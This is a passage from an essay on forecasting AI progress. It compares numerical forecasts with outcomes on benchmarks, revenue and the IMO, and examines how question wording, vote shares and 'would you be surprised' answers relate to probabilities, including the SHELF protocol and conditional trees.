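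Most of Christiano's 8% rested on a traditional theorem prover getting lucky in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough for gold. Instead, general-purpose language models won gold when the threshold was 35. That counts against his view more than the gold result alone does. However, he had also thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems, and the one problem neither model solved was of that kind.

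Luck in the choice of problems also mattered. More than 15% of the human contestants solved problem 3 in 2025, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that publicly available models could already sometimes solve medium-difficulty problems. The experimental models failed on the hardest problem, so they had little room left to show progress. If problem 3 had been harder, equally capable models might have earned both companies only silver, and Christiano might have gained his eighth of a bit.

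Christiano had also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, to test Yudkowsky's view more sharply, but they found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time. After an AI won gold, one reader of the original post commented that they had lost track of which models of the world the disagreement came from.

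## What numerical forecasts of AI progress record

Christiano and Yudkowsky gave numerical forecasts for one event, which isn't enough to judge either of them. Other people have forecast dozens of AI results at once. When the result is a test score or a sum of money, a forecaster can spread probability over all the values it might take. Anyone with this distribution can later calculate how much the result should have surprised the forecaster.

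### A contest in 2021

In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted progress in AI. Two of the six questions were about the best score any model would have by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. When the tests first appeared, the best scores were about 7% on MATH and 44% on MMLU.

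The forecasters expected scores of about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU, but the actual scores were 50% and 68%. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20% on MATH.

The MATH result came from a single paper, on the model Minerva, published one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, though the paper mentioned an unpublished score of about 20%. If the contest had closed two days earlier, people might have said the forecasters were too optimistic about MATH.

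Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the forecasters, who predicted 52% on MATH by 2025. He wrote that their forecast surprised him: "I'm not sure the top end of my range would have included 50%." He had not written that range down, so nobody can say how far off he was when models reached 50% the year after the forecast.

In mid-2022 he recorded probability distributions for the best scores in July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th.

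### What a percentile adds

A result's percentile is the probability that the forecaster gave to anything lower. Steinhardt gave a 41% chance to a MATH score lower than the actual one, so the models did slightly worse than his median estimate. They did somewhat better than his median on MMLU. Both misses were small. By his own distributions, the MATH result had an 82% chance of landing at least this far from the median, in either direction, and the MMLU result had a 68% chance.

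A percentile shows whether the models did better or worse than expected and by how much, which "I was surprised" alone does not. The scale is the same for a test score, a sum of money or a date. Steinhardt fixed his distributions a year before the results, so hindsight can't change the percentiles.

Percentiles also avoid the problem that an exact score can have a low probability without being surprising. The expert who thought 200 scores from 50.0% to 69.9% equally likely had given 61.3% a probability of only 0.5%, but it didn't surprise her. That score was at about the 57th percentile of her distribution, but above the 99th for her colleague, who had been 99% sure that the model would score 0.0%.

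A result near the middle of a forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster knew much. In 2021, someone who had never heard of AI could have called every MATH score from 0% to 100% equally likely, and the result of 50% would have landed in the middle. Over many forecasts, a well-calibrated forecaster should see about a tenth of the results fall in each tenth of the distribution. If nearly all of them fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles, the ranges are too wide, so a forecaster who is never surprised is also badly calibrated. Steinhardt's two results are consistent with good calibration, but also with ranges that were much too wide.

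### The 2022 tournament

The largest set of AI forecasts with known outcomes and named groups of forecasters comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes by 2025.

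The institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to each of four AI outcomes that occurred. The table also lists the surprisal, in bits, for each probability.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
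| AI gold at the IMO in July 2025 | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results were better than the forecasters had expected, but the errors varied widely in size. Giving a 43.5% probability to an outcome that then happened is barely an error. The superforecasters gave gold a 2.3% probability, about a quarter of Christiano's figure and a seventh of Yudkowsky's.

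The superforecasters' four surprisals add up to 15 bits and the experts' to 9. If the outcomes were independent, that 6-bit gap would mean the experts had given the whole set about 64 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the outcomes were not independent, because better language models raised all four results, so the totals may count one large mistake about AI four times.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, so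 they were less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The typical participant failed to beat two very simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

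The record also does not help much in deciding whom to trust about the distant future, because participants who did well on these short-term questions were no more or less worried than others about human extinction by 2100.

### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents came mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of anyone. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

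| Question | Figure given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
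| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The first five rows are benchmarks, and the forecasters did well on most of them. It helped that o3, a new OpenAI model, raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7% around the time of the survey. The forecasters did worst on Cybench, a hacking test. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen people gave and found that many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on such a test, so their numbers were partly forecasts of what companies would report. The price of a betting ticket is affected in the same way when the buyer doubts that the judges will recognise success.

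The last two rows cover outcomes outside the tests, and their median forecasts were off by factors of about two and three, in opposite directions. The survey's revenue figure was out of date, since the three companies' revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But even someone who knew this and expected revenue to triple, as the more optimistic respondents did, would have forecast $19.2 billion.

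Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also rose, though the median forecast was only 30%. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats. They were probably right, but OpenAI's definition also covered models that gave beginners meaningful help, and that was the condition models met. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

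Epoch AI's figures are medians, so they show that the Cybench score was 20 points above the median forecast but not how surprising this was to a typical respondent. One person who forecast 62% might have thought 82% almost impossible, while another might have given it a 20% chance.

### A panel of experts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters for numerical predictions. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or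 higher.

The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. The set had only 15, as a reader pointed out under the post. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that no earlier model had solved. The experts' forecast of 14% meant about two problems, so they were off by about three.

Other forecasts missed too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared panel forecasts with the results up to October. Todd is on the panel, so he was partly reviewing his own record. He had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most members expected, but the best model reached 94% by September. Most members also expected that by the end of 2026 models would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that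 take a person three hours. Models reached that level in April.

The panel's real-world forecasts were also too low, but by less. Most members had expected people to use AI in 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

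Todd gave ranges for his own five forecasts, which made them easier to grade. Three results fell inside his ranges, and the other two were far above them. He blames part of his error on thinking in percentage points. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as equal to going from 10% to 12%.

### Which way the errors ran

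Since 2021, superforecasters and panels of experts have mostly underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks, though SWE-bench Verified is an exception. Forecasts on real-world questions have been more mixed. They were too low for revenue, too high for public concern and about right for effects on the economy.

Forecasters who expect very fast progress have tended instead to overestimate it. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates programming and then AI research, and reaches superhuman abilities during 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the quantities they had forecast for 2025 were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, when the best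 actual score was 74.5%. However, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 overestimated how fast AI would progress in games and robotics and underestimated how fast it would progress in language and programming. They thought AI would write simple sorting programs in about 2026, but it did so in 2021. In another survey in mid-2022, researchers expected it to take years before a model could write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT, released a few months later, could write one.

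So no single correction, such as "halve every date", would make a new forecast accurate. Someone who knew only that experts had been too cautious about benchmarks might have adjusted the experts' forecasts for household robots in the wrong direction.

### Predictions worded as surprise

Many people who make public predictions about AI don't give numbers. *2025 in AI predictions* collects their statements and grades those whose deadlines have passed. Two of the statements are phrased in terms of surprise.

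In 2023 Jessica Taylor considered a puzzle that language models were failing, which asked for a sequence of 20 words with an exact number of doubled and tripled words. In a prediction for 2025, Taylor wrote "Wouldn't be surprised if this exact prompt got solved", but said that "something nearby that's easy for humans" would probably remain unsolved.

Nobody can grade the first half of Taylor's prediction, because it said only that a model solving the puzzle would be no surprise, which is compatible with either outcome. The second half can be graded because "probably" means more than 50%, although someone still has to decide which puzzles are nearby and easy. Taylor later marked the prediction false, having underestimated progress in language models, but that verdict can only apply to the second half.

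In 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of the year no single system would solve more than four of the tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage were using to track progress. He added, "I wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved." The collection marks the prediction correct because no system could do four. It also notes that AI could perhaps do one, a test of reading comprehension. If so, the outcome that wouldn't have shocked Marcus did not happen, but this doesn't count against him.

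Both remarks imply that the speaker gave the event some minimum probability, but neither specifies the number. Marcus thought it at least somewhat possible that AI would solve none of the tasks, which could mean 5% or 60%. A single outcome can't contradict a claim that vague. If he made fifty such remarks and none of the events happened, people might suspect him of using the phrase too freely, but they would have no stated probability to compare with that result.

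Saying "I would be surprised" is riskier, since the event may happen. If it does, a critic can show that the speaker expected something else, but not how strongly.

In the same collection, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 2025. None did. He had given that outcome 40%, so his penalty under logarithmic scoring is 1.3 bits, which anyone can add to his other scores. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Even if the solution holds up, McLau's score won't reflect that he was only nine months out, because he gave a probability for a single deadline. In that case, a distribution over dates would have shown how much better his view was than that of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed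 in December 2024, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

A forecaster can also give both a number and a statement about surprise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave 2031 as his median for AGI, but said he would have no "right to be surprised" if it came in 2028 or took much longer. The median alone would be compatible with near-certainty that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2032. The remark about surprise rules that out, but it doesn't show whether he gives AGI by 2028 a 10% or a 30% chance.

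### A wrong belief and a failed question

Numerical forecasts make forecasters look worse because they make errors visible. Elicitation succeeds when the number a person writes matches their credence, so a poor forecast does not show that the elicitation failed. A superforecaster who believed that an AI had a 2.3% chance of winning gold, and wrote 2.3%, reported her credence accurately. Her view of AI was wrong, unless she was just unlucky, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times.

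Misreporting a belief can also improve an expert's score. She might think an event is 60% likely but write 20% to seem cautious. If the event doesn't happen, she scores better than she would have with her real estimate. Checking forecasts against outcomes can show whether they were useful, but it takes other evidence to show whether the experts believed them.

Lifland and Kokotajlo give a small example of a published forecast that didn't accurately record what the forecasters' model predicted. Their team had published a graph of how quickly AI would become able to do longer programming tasks, but its curve contained an error. Progress in 2025 ran at 0.66 times the pace shown by that curve, but 1.04 times the pace in a central run of their actual forecasting model. The forecast therefore looks either much too fast or almost exactly right, depending on which curve counts as their prediction.

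### Every task, or every occupation

Surveys provide better evidence of failed elicitation, because researchers can ask one question in two forms and compare the answers. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks some participants about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about "full automation of labor", the point when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

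In the 2016 survey, the median forecast was 45 years until AI could do every task and 122 years until it could do every occupation. In 2022 the median dates were 2060 and 2164. The dates that Sarma and colleagues compared, 2047 and 2116, come from the 2023 survey of 2,778 participants and were still the most recent figures in early 2026. The gap between the two forecasts was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

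Some respondents may have assumed, as Sarma and colleagues do, that full automation also requires businesses to use the machines, but the definition requires only that the machines could be built. If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. One could object that a job is more than its tasks, since parents also have to trust a head teacher. That might justify a gap of some years, but a gap of 69 years is hard to defend.

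Different people answered the two questions, so the participants were not contradicting themselves. But as a group, they don't seem to have had one settled credence that both questions could reveal. News stories usually report only the task figure, which gives the impression that AI researchers expect human-level machines around the middle of this century, while the other figure alone would suggest that they expect them in the next century.

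AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to the two questions and showing how widely individuals disagree. This is more honest than reporting the answers to only one question. But neither group of respondents gave the combined date, and it would change if a future survey asked a third version of the question.

Estimates of very small probabilities depend even more on the form of the question. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

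A surprise question might have produced more consistent answers here, since both groups would probably have said that extinction by 2100 would surprise them. But that answer wouldn't have helped anyone decide how much to spend on preventing extinction, because a 5% risk and a 1 in 15 million risk justify very different budgets.

### Probabilities or vote shares

LEAP's best-known result comes from the panel's first survey, which described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

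The survey asked respondents, "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* objected that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 90% likely to win.

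Some arithmetic shows when the two coincide. Suppose a panellist gives the rapid scenario a credence of 20%. She expects 90% of the panel to choose it if progress really is rapid, and 15% to choose it even if progress isn't. The average share she should expect is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 18% + 12% = 30%

The panel scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average share, 30%, although her credence is 20%. If it scored them by plain distance from the result, her best answer would be the median share, 15%. Under squared error, her answer is certain to equal her credence only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and right, since 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 0% = 20%. Otherwise the two match only by coincidence, as they would if she expected shares of 60% and 10%, since 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%.

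If we run the calculation backwards, an answer of 23% from someone with these expectations implies a credence of about 11% in rapid progress, though the figure would differ for someone with other expectations. Probably few panellists did this calculation while answering a survey question more than three pages long. At least one later said that he had simply given his own probability.

The slow scenario already includes a good deal of progress, and there was no option for a world in which AI barely improves. The critic also feared that this would push people's answers upward.

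One of the report's authors replied in a personal capacity. He accepted that the report should have said "best matching", because a panellist who expects almost no progress would still have to choose the slow scenario. He thought the panellists were sophisticated enough to understand this, and added that some believed the slow scenario had already happened. But he defended presenting the results as probabilities. People may well disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so no outside fact can settle the question. The institute can instead settle it by the panel's own later verdict and reward accurate answers, a method researchers call intersubjective resolution. He noted that most of LEAP's questions have ordinary, checkable outcomes.

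In early December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reworded the result in its posts and report. The institute now says the average expert believes that 23% of panellists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The team maintained that the mistake did not affect the report's main findings, each of which rests on several questions.

The defence justifies asking panellists to predict the panel's verdict, but not calling the answer a probability of rapid progress. The critics were right about that, and the new wording reflects it. To avoid the problem, the institute could ask panellists first for their own probabilities for the three scenarios, and then for a prediction of how the panel will vote. It could still pay only for accuracy on the vote, and readers would also see the panellists' own probabilities, which they had thought they were getting.

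## Getting from surprise answers to probabilities

A survey about surprise also produces a share of votes rather than a probability. If nine in ten experts say they would be surprised if an AI model finished a four-week software project by the end of 2027, a journalist could easily misreport this as a 10% chance.

Surprise answers still have some merit as forecasts, because they are quick to collect and people who dislike numbers will give them. Ginther and Cheng (2018), writing about jurors, compared the question "How surprised would you be if the fact were not true?" with a request for the probability that the fact is true. They thought people might find surprise easier to judge without calculating, whereas probability frightens some people and leads others to misapply half-remembered rules.

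The argument for treating surprise answers as forecasts has three premises:

1. Each expert has a stable surprise threshold, so "I would be surprised" always means a credence below the same figure.
2. Different experts have similar thresholds, so the answer means much the same from all of them.
3. Answers can therefore be combined, and the more experts an event would surprise, the less likely it is.

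The European doctors provide the best test of the first two premises, and their answers gave little support to either. Most of the GPs contradicted themselves at least once, and their thresholds varied widely. Practice may improve consistency. In White and colleagues' study, half of the GPs who had used the surprise question at work were fully consistent, compared with a third of those who never had. But about half of those who had never used it were Italian, so another difference between the Italian GPs and the rest could explain the gap.

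### Counting surprised experts

Suppose Ana gives the four-week project a 30% chance of success, and is surprised by anything she thought less than 50% likely. Ben gives it a 20% chance, and is surprised only by things he thought less than 10% likely. Ana says that success would surprise her, and Ben says that it wouldn't. A listener would think Ben was more optimistic about AI, although Ana thinks success is more likely than he does.

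A larger sample doesn't solve this if thresholds differ between groups. If economists tend to have higher thresholds than engineers, they will look more sceptical about AI in a survey even when both groups have the same credences.

Suppose ten experts all give the project a 20% chance and all have thresholds of 25% or more, so all ten say they would be surprised. Reading the share of unsurprised experts as a probability would then give 0%. If the experts' thresholds were all 15%, it would give 100%, though nobody's view of AI had changed. Anthropic's "0 of 16" was the same sort of figure, with a cut-off of 50%.

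The share of experts who are unsurprised equals the probability they give if they all have the same credence and their thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A credence of 20%, for example, will then be at or above the thresholds of a fifth of them, so a fifth will be unsurprised. Real people's answers can differ greatly from this. More than three-quarters of the GPs were unsurprised by a death to which they gave an average chance of 49%.

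If the thresholds are known, combined answers give a range for the group's average credence. Suppose ten experts each have a threshold of 40%, and seven say they would be surprised. Those seven have credences below 40%, and the other three have credences of at least 40%. The average is therefore at least (7 × 0% + 3 × 40%) / 10 = 12%, and below (7 × 40% + 3 × 100%) / 10 = 58%. Most people would find this range less useful than a single expert's estimate of "about 30%".

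### Dates and very small chances

Surprise answers for successive years are also hard to combine. Suppose an expert with a threshold of 20% would be surprised if a model finished the project by the end of 2027, but not by the end of 2028. Her credence is below 20% for the earlier date and at least 20% for the later one. The probability she gives to success during 2028 could be 2%, if her two credences are 19% and 21%, or 88%, if they are 2% and 90%.

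Someone planning a budget for 2028 needs the difference between the chance of success by the end of 2027 and the chance by the end of 2028. If the expert had put these at 10% and 28%, the chance of a first success during 2028 would be 18%. If no model had succeeded by the end of 2027, that chance would rise to 18/90, or 20%.

Asking about each year separately creates a different problem. Suppose an expert thinks that each year, if success hasn't come yet, there is an 8% chance it will come that year. If she is surprised by anything she thought less than 10% likely, success in any particular year would surprise her. But the chance of success within ten years is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. An interviewer who collected ten answers of "I would be surprised" might wrongly conclude that she expected a decade without success.

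Yes-or-no answers also don't distinguish between small probabilities. An expert who is surprised by anything with less than a 10% chance will say "I would be surprised" whether she thinks the chance is 1% or 0.01%. But a precaution against a $20 million loss is worth up to $200,000 if the chance is 1%, and only up to $2,000 if it is 0.01%. Asking how surprised she would be might get "very" for 1% and "extremely" for 0.01%, but nobody can calculate what the precaution is worth from those words either.

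### When the threshold is known

An interviewer who knows an expert's threshold for surprise can use her answers to the double surprise question to put bounds on her credence in success. Write *t* for the threshold and *p* for the credence. Success would surprise her if *p* is below *t*. Failure would surprise her if its probability, 1 − *p*, is below *t*, which is the same as *p* being above 1 − *t*. If neither would surprise her, *p* is between *t* and 1 − *t*.

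She can be unsurprised by both success and failure only if *t* is 50% or less. If *t* were 60%, she would have to give each outcome a probability of at least 60%, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%. At that threshold, she could instead be surprised by both outcomes.

| What would surprise her | Credence in success if *t* = 20% | Credence in success if *t* = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | Below 20% | At most 40% |
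| Failure only | Above 80% | At least 60% |
| Neither | 20% to 80% | Impossible |
| Both | Impossible | Between 40% and 60% |

An answer in one of the impossible cells can show that an assumption is wrong. If an interviewer believes an expert's threshold is 60%, and the expert says neither outcome would surprise her, either the 60% is wrong or she has different thresholds for success and failure. A quarter of White and colleagues' GPs had thresholds of 65% or more for a patient's death. If they used the same threshold for survival, they could not consistently say that neither outcome would surprise them. Yet the two GPs in Veldhoven and colleagues' study often gave that answer.

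Different thresholds for success and failure are quite plausible, since people may find bad news or rapid change more startling than its absence. An interviewer who knows both thresholds can still put bounds on an expert's credence. For example, an expert with a threshold of 60% for success and 20% for failure, who would be surprised by neither, has a credence in success between 60% and 80%. If an expert would be surprised by neither outcome, the two thresholds can't add up to more than 100%. White and colleagues planned to compare their GPs' answers about death and survival with the stated probabilities, which could show how much the two thresholds differ.

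### Measuring a threshold with practice questions

An interviewer can measure an AI expert's threshold as White and colleagues measured the GPs', with claims about AI in place of patients. With ten claims, sorted by the percentages she gives them, the result might look like this:

| Stated chance | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 35% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
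| Surprised? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The expert is never surprised by claims she considers more than 25% likely, so her threshold is 25%. She was also unsurprised by a claim she put at 20%, so her range of inconsistency is five percentage points. If her later answers follow the same pattern, she considers a claim at most 25% likely when she says "I would be surprised" and at least 20% likely when she says "I would not be surprised."

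It would be better to ask all the surprise questions on one day and all the percentages on another, in a different order, so that the expert can't easily choose percentages to match her surprise answers. The interviewer should also add claims near the point where her surprise answers change, because those show the most about her threshold.

An expert who can give percentages for ten practice claims can also give one for the claim that matters, so for a single claim the interviewer should simply ask for it. A measured threshold is more useful for interpreting past statements, such as an expert's years of public remarks about what would and wouldn't surprise her. It could also help when there are hundreds of claims and time only for quick answers. Even in these cases, a threshold measured on practice claims may not carry over to real ones, as the results from the Dutch practice suggested.

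Practice questions whose answers the interviewer knows can also test how reliable an expert's percentages are. The Cooke protocol, a formal elicitation procedure, includes such "seed" questions and gives more weight to experts who do well on them. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, reports that forecasts weighted this way have done better than equally weighted ones. But the analyses mostly tested this on other seed questions, not on the unknown quantities that people wanted forecasts of. For AI, a seed question could be about a benchmark score published last week that the expert hasn't seen.

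### How a formal protocol uses surprise

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a package of documents, templates and software for eliciting probability distributions from a group of experts or a single expert. People have used it to make forecasts about as long-range as many of those about AI. In 2014 O'Hagan, who helped develop it, led five experts in estimating how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over in the UK would have in 2035.

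SHELF asks about surprise at the start and then moves on to numbers. Suppose the unknown quantity is the length of the longest software project that a model will complete by the end of 2027, measured in an engineer's working days. An expert using SHELF's quartile method would go through these steps:

1. **Plausible range.** She names a lower and an upper limit, such that a true value outside them would be very surprising. She chooses 2 and 120 days.
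2. **Median.** She names a value that the result is equally likely to be above or below. She chooses 10 days.
3. **Quartiles.** She splits each half into two equally likely parts, at 5 and 18 days.
4. **A check.** She imagines winning a prize if the result falls in an interval of her choice. The four intervals are 2 to 5, 5 to 10, 10 to 18 and 18 to 120 days. If she clearly prefers one of them, she needs to change her numbers.

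Four weeks is 20 working days. She gives a 25% chance to anything above 18 days, so her probability that the project takes four weeks or longer is a little under 25%. The limits of 2 and 120 days show only that she considers this possible.

O'Hagan explains that it doesn't matter whether the expert thinks of the range as 95%, 99% or "almost sure". Its purpose is to make her consider the extremes before she makes a best guess, because people who start from a best guess tend to choose too narrow a range around it. The software later fits a probability curve to her median and quartiles, and uses the limits of the range, if at all, only to set where the curve ends.

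The facilitator then tests the limits. *Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Outcomes* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) adapts SHELF for estimating how many patients will survive beyond the end of a clinical trial. Each expert imagines hearing a report of a value above her upper limit. She should suspect a mistake in the report, and if she would believe it instead, the limit is too low. This standard is much stricter than ordinary surprise. A GP might be surprised by a death she thought 30% likely, but she is unlikely to suspect an error in the death certificate.

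Asking for a 95% bound instead of a "plausible" one may not give a more exact limit. O'Hagan tested this with people on a training course, who imagined being a taxi driver with a 22-mile trip to Heathrow airport that usually takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. This was one small sample, but it suggests that people's answers may not reflect the percentage in the question. In other studies, ranges that people gave as 95% certain contained the true value as little as 65% of the time.

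The order of numerical questions also affects the answers. O'Hagan asked people for the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales were recorded as Muslim in the 2011 census, and for the probability that more than 2 million were. About 90 people answered in each order, and those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both. This is one reason SHELF's quartile method has experts supply all the numbers themselves. An interviewer who opens with "Could a model do a year-long project?" may raise an expert's later estimates in the same way.

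In a group, the experts write their answers privately, then compare and discuss them. Oakley and colleagues point out that hearing a respected colleague call a value above one's upper limit plausible is different from imagining a report of such a value, and that it makes some people widen their range. Finally, the group agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. This is more than counting votes, though loud or senior members can still sway the result. O'Hagan concedes that nobody can say which of the leading protocols is most accurate, because tests with real experts in their own field have seemed impractical.

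### Events that would change minds

Sometimes an interviewer wants to know what to watch for more than how likely something is. Asking "What would surprise you?" often gets the wrong kind of answer for this purpose. An expert may name something too unlikely to be worth watching for, or something startling that wouldn't change her view of AI.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a more direct method in *Conditional Trees*, for the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each participant gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that probability a lot. The events had to be at least 10% likely. Participants usually named one event for each of three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, and said how the probability would change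 after each event. These answers formed a "conditional tree", a diagram of events that make later events more or less likely.

The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions with resolution criteria. They then estimated each question's value of information, which is how much its answer would change a forecaster's belief on average. Write *U* for the ultimate claim and *C* for the possible event. The measure is

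*P*(*C*) × *D*(*P*(*U* given *C*), *P*(*U*)) + *P*(not-*C*) × *D*(*P*(*U* given not-*C*), *P*(*U*))

Here *D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). It measures in bits how far the new probability *q* is from the old one *p*, and is zero if they are the same.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that a model will complete the four-week project by the end of 2027. The expert considers two events that could happen in the first half of that year. In one, a developer reveals that it has secretly had a model doing three-week projects. In the other, a model completes a two-week project.

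| | Secret model revealed | Two-week project completed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 1% | 40% |
| Credence in the four-week project if it happens | 90% | 35% |
| Credence if it doesn't happen | 19.3% | 10% |
| Surprisal if it happens | 6.6 bits | 1.3 bits |
| Value of information | 0.017 bits | 0.067 bits |
| Share of her uncertainty it removes on average | 2.3% | 9.3% |

The revelation would surprise her and change her mind far more than the two-week project would, but it will almost certainly not happen. The project is four times as informative because she will probably learn something whether or not a model manages it. If none does by the end of June, she halves her estimate. Surprisal depends only on the probability of the event, whereas value of information also depends on what the event would show about something else.

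Eight superforecasters rated some of the new questions alongside ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The new questions with answers due by 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as the website questions. The best of them asked whether AI systems would shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet or other parts of ordinary life. Learning the answer would remove 3.55% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction on average, compared with 0.28% for the best website question.

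The comparison somewhat favoured the new questions. McCaslin and colleagues had chosen most of them from the 75 because they scored well in quick early ratings, many of which came from the same eight superforecasters. The website questions were just the popular ones, and their writers hadn't been trying to inform anyone about extinction. The ratings also varied a lot from person to person, and the best 2030 question ranked first partly because of one strongly positive opinion.

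A deeper problem is that the forecasters were predicting how they would change their minds, and people can be wrong about this, just as they can be wrong about what will surprise them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether forecasters update as they said they would, starting in 2030, when questions begin to resolve.

Even with the 10% rule, interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events rather than duller, more probable ones, and the interviewers thought their own technique might have encouraged this. Asking only what would surprise someone would probably draw even more dramatic answers.

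### An interview from start to finish

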